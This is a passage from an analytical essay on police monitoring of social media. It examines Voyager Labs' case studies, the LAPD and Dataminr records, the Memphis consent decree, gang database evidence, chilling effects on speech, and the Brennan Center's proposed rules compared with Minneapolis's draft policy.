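3. It then analyzed friends of friends, people with no direct connection to Saber. It reported that at least some of his network had an "affinity" for violent, radical ideologies, and suggested that this reflected on Saber.
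4. It found 58 connections who indicated that they lived in New York City, and classified two of them as threats. Its reasons were that they worked for U.S. government agencies, were associated with Saber and had connections to "known extremist accounts".

Apart from taking a job and having online contacts, nothing that either person wrote or did is among the reasons in step 4. The Brennan Center's guide calls the case study "a roadmap for guilt by association". Levinson-Waldman and Mary Pat Dwyer, then a fellow at the Center, make the same objection in the Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises Police* (2021), calling the reasoning a "logical leap". They point out that online contacts include distant relatives, old classmates and people someone met once. A person may not know what these contacts believe, let alone agree with them.

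Police had an obvious reason to look at Saber, since he had called on people to spread a dangerous disease. The problem is that the analysis quickly moved on to people who hadn't. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of harmless people, it would flag about 40 of his 4,000 friends. If each friend had a few hundred friends, checking them too could produce thousands of false alarms. Levinson-Waldman and Dwyer warn of "thousands or even millions of false positives" if police looked for everyone who shared interests with violent people.

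Voyager's other case study was about Adam Alsahli, who attacked a naval air station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in May 2020. Voyager said its software could rate people green, orange or red for their ties to Islamic fundamentalism or extremism, within minutes and without human involvement. It rated Alsahli orange, after highlighting his "pictures with Islamic themes" and pride in his Arab heritage. Levinson-Waldman and Dwyer argue that these criteria would flag millions of people who are Muslim or speak Arabic. They also argue that even a correct rating would be of little use to police, because holding extreme views is neither a crime nor evidence of planning one.

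Voyager Labs' case study, *Corpus Christi Naval Air Station Shooter Adam Alsahli*, is also poor evidence that the software works. The company wrote it after the attack, when it already knew what Alsahli had done, and the rating it highlighted was still only the middle one. The company added that its police clients valued the software for finding new leads, but this is a vendor's report of customer satisfaction. Levinson-Waldman and Dwyer say Voyager offered no proof that it could measure ideology accurately. They also suspect bias because both case studies concern Muslim men. Two examples from one company's sales material can't establish bias, but the Alsahli study's reliance on ordinary religious content makes their suspicion reasonable.

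The records contain less detail about how the LAPD used Voyager. The department was especially interested in a tool that quickly analyzed the data social media companies hand over under a warrant. Analyzing that data raises fewer constitutional problems than mapping strangers' friendships. An officer asked Voyager to leave out a feature for tracking changes to a profile because it was too close to "active monitoring", and another worried about a public outcry like the one over Geofeedia. The trial ended in November 2019, but the department kept using some of the technology, according to the Daily Dot. It discussed buying licenses in 2020 but said it couldn't because of projected budget shortfalls from the pandemic.

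### Meta's letter and lawsuit

The disclosures prompted Facebook's parent company, Meta, to write to Moore on November 11, 2021. Citing the Brennan Center's documents, Meta (2021) demanded that the LAPD stop using fake accounts, impersonating people and collecting data for surveillance on Facebook. Roy Austin, the Meta lawyer who signed the letter, conceded that the legitimacy of the department's policies "may be up to the LAPD" but said that officers still had to follow Facebook's rules. He said Meta would disable any fake accounts it identified and take action against vendors that broke its terms.

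Dwyer and Levinson-Waldman welcomed the letter but called it a first step. They wanted Meta to look for the LAPD's fake accounts using the tools it already used against coordinated networks of fake accounts. They also wanted it to consider limiting or banning the department's use of Facebook. They complained that Meta had been tougher on academics who studied misinformation with users' consent than on companies that worked with police. Twitter suspended ABTShield's developer account that December, after the Guardian asked about it, but kept working with Dataminr.

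Meta sued Voyager on January 12, 2023. The Brennan Center says the lawsuit relied heavily on the Los Angeles documents. Writing for Meta in *Leading the Fight Against Scraping-for-Hire*, Romero (2023) said Voyager had used fake accounts to copy profiles, posts, friend lists and photos that were visible to any logged-in user. MediaPost's *Analytics Company Voyager Labs Settles Scraping Battle With Meta* reported that Voyager allegedly used 38,000 fake accounts to scrape data from more than 600,000 users. Voyager argued that Meta's claims were vague, that Meta had confused it with its subsidiaries, and that the California court lacked jurisdiction over the hacking claims. The judge let the case proceed in May 2024.

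The companies settled that December. Voyager agreed to pay Meta an undisclosed sum, stop scraping Facebook and Instagram, and permanently delete the data it had taken from them. The settlement left Meta's allegations unproven and placed no limits on the police.

These events cast doubt on Levinson-Waldman's 2019 view that police had largely lost access to monitoring tools. The LAPD began its Voyager trial in July of that year. It then tried ABTShield and bought a product from Media Sonar, a company that Facebook had cut off in 2017. The platforms' bans ended the department's use of Geofeedia, but a lack of money stopped it from buying Voyager. By November 2021 Levinson-Waldman had effectively moved away from her earlier view. She and Dwyer wrote that Voyager, Media Sonar and Dataminr were still harvesting social media data years after the bans, and asked whether the platforms were doing enough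 to block them.

### Alerts about a meeting and about Gaza protests

LAPD emails included an alert about an event where Levinson-Waldman spoke about the Los Angeles records. The event was a meeting on May 17, 2022, of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group that opposes police surveillance. In an article for the Brennan Center (2022), she wrote that people listened to a panel, asked questions and had tacos. That August, Robin Petering, one of the venue's founders, obtained LAPD emails that mentioned the venue. The alert was among them. It came from a company named NC4, labeled the event a "Planned Protest", warned of possible disruptions and said the group was protesting "alleged LAPD social media surveillance".

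The coalition's announcement may explain some of the confusion. In the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Community Townhall Recording Here* (2022), the organizers called the event "a Call to Action" and urged people to "Join the Fight!" But they also called it a town hall and gave Zoom details, so anyone who read the whole announcement should have understood what the event was. Levinson-Waldman worried that such an alert could put officers in an aggressive frame of mind if they were sent to the venue. Her account doesn't mention any police response.

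NC4 appeared nowhere in the 10,000 pages, and she asked whether the department had fully disclosed its tools. The department may have withheld records, or it could have started receiving NC4's alerts in the eight months between the last release of those records, in September 2021, and the meeting.

The Los Angeles Police Department's statements about Dataminr were less reliable. In 2020 the department told The Intercept that it had tried the product without signing a contract, and denied using it in connection with the early protests over George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer. L.A. Taco's *Official Emails Show That LAPD Worked With A Controversial Social Media Surveillance* (2021) reported that hundreds of emails contradicted the denial.

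In March 2025 The Intercept published more LAPD emails, from October 2023 to April 2024. In that period Dataminr alerted the department to more than 50 protests, including at least a dozen before they took place. Many concerned the war in Gaza. The department received some alerts through feeds with names like "LA demonstrations" and "Domestic Demonstrations Awareness". Others were about protests in Chicago, Philadelphia and Boston, and The Intercept couldn't tell whether the department had wanted those. The "L.A. Threats and Disruptions" alerts included tweets from Taylor Swift fans who were angry at Ticketmaster. The emails don't show whether the alerts affected how police handled any protest.

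One alert came from a Dataminr account manager, who emailed three officers on October 12, 2023, about a protest planned for two days later at the Israeli consulate and included a link to a professor's tweet. Dataminr had previously told The Intercept that every user of its alert product has access to "the exact same alerts" and chooses which to receive. The email looks more like personal service, though a single email isn't enough to show that this was normal.

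Neither Dataminr nor the LAPD answered The Intercept's questions for the article. Dataminr has long argued that its work for police is news reporting, not surveillance, because anyone browsing social media could see the same posts. But in its marketing to police, it claimed that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1% of the data it takes in each day. Unlike Voyager, Dataminr didn't need fake accounts to get tweets, because it bought access to every public post from Twitter (later X). For years, the platform's rules banned using its data to monitor protests, and neither Dataminr nor the platform would explain how Dataminr's alerts complied.

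## Effects on protest and minority communities, and the rules she proposes

### The "Bob Smith" account in Memphis

The Los Angeles emails don't show what police did with the alerts about protests, but a lawsuit in Memphis, Tennessee, revealed more about how police there used what they found online. They ran a Facebook profile under the name Bob Smith, with a generic picture, and sent friend requests to local organizers, including Black Lives Matter activists. Levinson-Waldman explains in the 2019 essay that police used what they saw to compile dossiers on activists. They also tracked block parties and school supply drives, which she calls a waste of resources that damages relations with the community.

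According to the essay, the dossiers circulated within the department. The Brennan Center's *Principles for Social Media Use by Law Enforcement* (2024) reports that police also shared them with the city council and several other law enforcement agencies.

Memphis was unusual because a federal court order already prohibited this. In 1976 newspapers revealed that a police intelligence unit had kept files on activists for more than a decade, and the city burned the files while the ACLU was trying to preserve them. The lawsuit that followed ended in 1978 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The decree banned the city from gathering "political intelligence" on people's beliefs, associations and other First Amendment activity, according to the ACLU of Tennessee's *Formal Demand for Investigation into Violations of the Modified Kendrick Consent Decree* (2026).

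In her October 2018 lecture, Levinson-Waldman understated how well the ACLU's new case was going when she said that a judge had let it go forward, so the ACLU at least had an arguable claim. The *Opinion and Order* (2020) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee says the court had already found on August 10, 2018, that Memphis had violated parts of the decree. The Memphis Flyer reported that the violations included the Bob Smith profile and a failure to tell officers properly what the decree required. After the lecture, the judge ordered new policies and training and appointed a monitoring team. Levinson-Waldman joined the team as an expert on social media monitoring and disclosed this in a footnote to the essay.

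The clearest change since then is to the rules in the decree, which the court updated in 2020 to cover social media. If an investigation is likely to collect information about First Amendment activity, the police director or a designee must now approve it in writing, for no more than 90 days at a time. The approval must include findings that interference with First Amendment rights is unavoidable and that officers are using the least intrusive technique available.

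There is less evidence about how much police behavior changed. In January 2025 the judge approved a plan to replace the outside monitor, Edward Stanton, with two lawyers employed by the city and guided by three outside experts, including Levinson-Waldman. The city, the ACLU, Stanton and the experts supported the plan, which suggests they thought the department needed less supervision. Bruce Kramer, the lawyer who first sued the city in 1976, thought the monitoring team had done well but told the Institute for Public Service Reporting Memphis that the city's lawyers are "only going to see what the city wants to give them". The city can ask to end oversight 18 months after the handover period.

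Stanton was supposed to hand over the monitor's role by the end of September 2025, but the ACLU of Tennessee was still writing to him as the monitor in April 2026, with Levinson-Waldman listed among the experts. It wanted an investigation of the March 28 "No Kings" march, where it said police had pepper-sprayed and arrested peaceful marchers. The city confirmed an independent investigation, and the state dropped charges against three marchers. The ACLU of Tennessee's guide *The Kendrick Consent Decree*, which describes the decree as still in force, says the ACLU asked the court for a hearing in June. The dispute is mostly about physical force, though the ACLU also asked whether police had kept or shared images of marchers. It did not allege another fake account.

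### How friends and likes become evidence of gang membership

Levinson-Waldman describes two New York criminal cases that show how differently police and prosecutors can use social media. In June 2014, police and the Manhattan district attorney brought what was then the largest gang case in the city's history, indicting over 100 people in Harlem. Investigators had reviewed more than a million social media pages, and the indictments cited hundreds of Facebook posts and messages, including some in which gang members bragged about murders.

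Jelani Henry was a Harlem teenager whose brother belonged to a "crew", a loose group of young people from the same neighborhood. A witness wrongly picked Henry out of a lineup for an attempted murder. In court, he was described as a member of a violent gang because he appeared in photos with crew members and had liked and commented on their videos. He spent two years in the Rikers Island jail, including about nine months in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped the case.

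The Brennan Center (2020) wrote that police arrested Henry "based largely on his social media associations". Social media plays a smaller role in the essay's account, which includes a mistaken lineup identification. The photos and likes seem to have mattered more in keeping him in jail than in making him a suspect. That is still serious, because they were such weak evidence. Liking a neighbor's video shows only that someone saw it and pressed a button, perhaps to be polite, whereas boasting about a murder is evidence about a crime, even if the boast could be false.

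Gang databases can make this kind of inference permanent. The Brennan Center's principles cite a 2023 report by the New York police department's inspector general, which found that officers could add someone to the gang database based solely on "self-admission" in social media posts, including language, symbols, pictures and colors associated with a gang. According to the principles, a photo with a known member or a particular emoji was enough. About 99% of the people in the database were Black or Latino. People listed as gang members may face higher bail and rougher treatment in traffic stops. However, the inspector general found no evidence of specific harms from the database and did not investigate them, saying they would be hard to assess.

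Young people also have reasons to look more dangerous online than they are. The sociologist Forrest Stuart interviewed a young man who had borrowed a gun, taken photos with it in several places in one afternoon, and posted them over time. He didn't carry a gun but wanted people to think he did, so that he would feel safer in public. An officer who took the photos at face value would have concluded that he was regularly armed.

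### Boston and Washington

Boston police have more recently extended this reasoning to relatives and acquaintances. In May 2026 the Brennan Center (2026) released over 1,000 pages of Boston police records, more than six years after it first asked for them. The department's Youth Violence Strike Force monitors minors online for signs of gang activity and violent crime. It tells officers to watch the accounts of gang members' relatives and "associates" too, even if nobody suspects them of anything. The strike force has also used clothing to confirm gang membership, and the department's gang database includes people added just for wearing Chicago Bulls clothes or certain brands of sneakers.

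Analysts at the city's fusion center use aliases mainly to view posts, but they may also send friend requests and messages without saying they work for the police. They don't have to document their continuing use of an alias, and the center has no central audit trail. They may look more often at the accounts of people who promote public events. The fusion center, which earlier used Geofeedia to track Black Lives Matter and Muslim hashtags, still has no policy specifically on targeting individuals on social media, and the department's broader rules are unfinished.

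Some of these findings come from conversations with a police department lawyer, so they are good evidence of what the department allows. They don't show how many minors or relatives officers have watched. Without an audit trail, the fusion center might also have trouble reconstructing what its analysts did.

Police in Washington, D.C., eventually released far more records. The Brennan Center and Data for Black Lives, an advocacy group, requested them in December 2020, received a small number after nine months, and had almost 750,000 pages in total after suing. Privacy International's *Washington, DC police surveil social media profiles* summarizes the findings, which Ivey Dyson, Yeshi Milner and Helen Griffiths published in April 2024. For years, police had used online tools to monitor protests and collect data on individual users and their connections. In sales pitches, as in Los Angeles,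 vendors claimed they could do things like compile a list of "thought leaders" from posts. Baltimore police told the Brennan Center that they had stopped using monitoring software.

### Does monitoring make people say less?

Levinson-Waldman and her colleagues argue that this monitoring discourages political speech. If so, Black and Hispanic people could lose the most. Her essay cites a 2018 Pew survey in which half of Black and Hispanic users said social media was an important place for them to express political views, compared with 32% of white users.

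The principles support the claim with one study, cited through a 2016 article in The Atlantic. In the study, Elizabeth Stoycheff found that people were less willing to share minority opinions online after being reminded that the government monitors online activity. The effect was stronger among people who thought they had nothing to hide. The study is better evidence of cause and effect than an interview, because the researcher supplied the reminder. But people's willingness to speak after a reminder about government surveillance may not match how they behave over months when a local police department is watching.

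The prompt also matters because police usually monitor people without telling them. Much of the chilling effect therefore probably comes from news coverage, lawsuits and disclosures like the Brennan Center's, and it could spread to people police never watched.

In 2022, Levinson-Waldman and Gabriella Sanchez quoted an environmental activist who said that after learning about police surveillance, "I stopped sharing and making these kinds of posts." She wondered whether it was safe to post political beliefs or photos of her children. A Black Lives Matter organizer said the local FBI called three minutes after she created a Facebook event for a vigil. Both had direct reasons to think that the authorities were watching. Their accounts make it believable that monitoring silences some people, but can't show how common this is. Together with the experiment, they support a modest version of the claim,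 that people who know or suspect that police are watching sometimes say less.

### The police case for monitoring

Police have good reasons to look at social media. Murillo and colleagues mention confirming alibis, tracing threats before anyone gets hurt and collecting evidence of crimes. Police also want to know how many people will attend an event and whether anyone plans to attack it.

The Brennan Center concedes much of this. It says targeted use of social media can be "both appropriate and productive", and that a specific, credible threat in a public post can be enough for the FBI to open an investigation. It also accepts that police can use social media to prepare for public events when less intrusive methods won't do. The dispute is mostly about broad monitoring, in which police collect posts without a particular suspect or crime in mind.

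The Center says little empirical evidence supports broad monitoring, but also that the subject is understudied. Its best evidence against the practice is a 2021 review by Department of Homeland Security lawyers of how the department gathered intelligence during the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon. The lawyers found that agents who searched social media and other open sources for threats often collected "information of limited value", including memes, hyperbole and protected political speech. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, set up alerts for the word "bomb" and got posts calling pizza or beer "the bomb". As far as the ACLU could tell, Boston's Geofeedia alerts were no more useful against terrorism.

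Before the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021, many social media posts suggested that there would be violence. The Brennan Center emphasizes that law enforcement played down these warnings, and suggests that political sympathies affected which threats officers took seriously. If that's right, collecting more posts would not have helped much. But someone had to read the posts to recognize the threat, which is a point in favor of some monitoring.

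These examples come mainly from critics of monitoring, while police and vendors tend to cite successes, such as the runaway girl in Nick Selby's account. A fair test would count the real threats a tool found, its false alarms, and the threats police would have learned about anyway. None of the departments discussed here has published such figures. There is too little evidence to conclude that broad monitoring never works or to justify the claims vendors make.

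### From the 2019 essay to the 2024 principles

Levinson-Waldman ended her essay by proposing that police publish their policies, explain how they use social media, and set up oversight and procedures for dealing with misuse. She also called for limits on undercover accounts, monitoring of First Amendment activity, and surveillance of juveniles, but did not say what those limits should be.

The Brennan Center's principles are much more specific:

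- Police may view or collect social media data only if specific facts give them reasonable grounds to believe it is relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Planning for public events is the main exception.
- Before a protest or other major event, police may look at public posts only to decide what resources they need to keep people safe, and only if credible facts point to a safety concern. The chief or a named senior official must approve, and officers must record their search terms and reasons. Reading the permit application or calling the organizer is preferable.
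- If an investigation is likely to collect information about First Amendment activity, officers must first document why this is unavoidable and how they will minimize it. A supervisor must approve, and the chief or a senior designee must review the collection at least every 45 days.
- Police should use undercover accounts "extremely sparingly if at all". To impersonate a real person, they need that person's permission, which the person can withdraw at any time.
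- Police should not keep data from event monitoring past the event date unless they find signs of a crime. Sharing data with another agency requires a specific justification and a written agreement.
- A city should hold public hearings before buying monitoring products, and an independent party should verify that they work. Vendors must agree to follow the relevant rules.
- Departments should report on their monitoring at least every two years, and independent auditors should publish their findings.

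The rule on First Amendment activity borrows from the Memphis decree, including the requirement that collection be "unavoidably necessary". But it calls for reviews every 45 days, half the decree's 90-day limit on approvals. The principles have no separate section on juveniles, whom the essay had singled out, and discuss them mainly as people whose slang, memes and clothes police easily misread.

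The first rule covers even viewing a public page. Taken literally, it could stop an officer from checking a public profile to decide whether a tip deserves an investigation. Police would probably object to that more than to limits on undercover accounts or software, and preventing one look at a public page protects little privacy.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2022) confirmed that no federal law specifically governs how police use information from social media, so departments can mostly choose whether to adopt the principles. The Brennan Center suggests legislation that would let people sue over violations. Only about half of the departments it surveyed publish a policy. Many of these policies allow undercover accounts, but only a fraction include basic limits such as reasonable suspicion of a crime or regular review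 by a supervisor.

### Minneapolis's draft policy

In April 2022, the Minnesota Department of Human Rights found that Minneapolis police had used covert social media accounts to target Black leaders, Black organizations and elected officials "without a public safety objective", as KARE 11 reported. The city attorney's office said it could find no proof, and the city paused settlement talks, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis puts MPD talks on hold until MN Human Rights provides evidence* (2022). The city still agreed in 2023 to a court-enforced settlement that requires supervisors to review undercover accounts regularly. The settlement came out of the state's investigation, although the Brennan Center attributes it in its principles to a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

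The Minneapolis Police Department's draft policy, *Social Media Use in Investigations*, is stricter than its existing rule, which mainly requires officers to register covert accounts and the department to check once a year that they are still active. Under the draft, a deputy chief would have to approve each account in writing. Supervisors would review accounts every 30 days if officers were exchanging direct messages, every 120 days if not, and every day that an officer exchanged messages with a minor. That is more concrete protection for minors than the essay offered. Officers would also record the race, age and gender of each person they investigated through social media, which could help reveal bias.

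In other ways the draft falls well short of the principles. Officers could look at public posts for "any legitimate law enforcement or public safety purpose" without approval. The draft bans profiling by race and other protected traits, but has no rule about protests or political speech. It doesn't mention vendors of monitoring software or independent audits. It would also widen the permitted use of covert accounts. The existing rule defines them as accounts for "investigating criminal activity", and the draft adds intelligence gathering related to public safety, according to a Minneapolis Police Department comparison of the two.

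The draft would require officers to log posts, comments and direct messages from a covert account, but not likes or friend requests. This gap matters for cases like Memphis, because an officer could befriend dozens of activists and read their posts for months without logging anything. The deputy chief's approval and the register would show that the account existed, but not necessarily whom the officer had befriended.

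A marked-up copy of the draft, apparently from a local campaign group, adds language meant to fix some of these problems. The language comes from the Brennan Center's principles, which the copy credits to Levinson-Waldman. The additions would require officers to name the people they want to connect with and to renew approval every 60 days. The city opened its draft for 45 days of public comment on February 4, 2026. The draft was not among the approved policies listed on July 14 in the City of Minneapolis' *Implementation updates* (2026).
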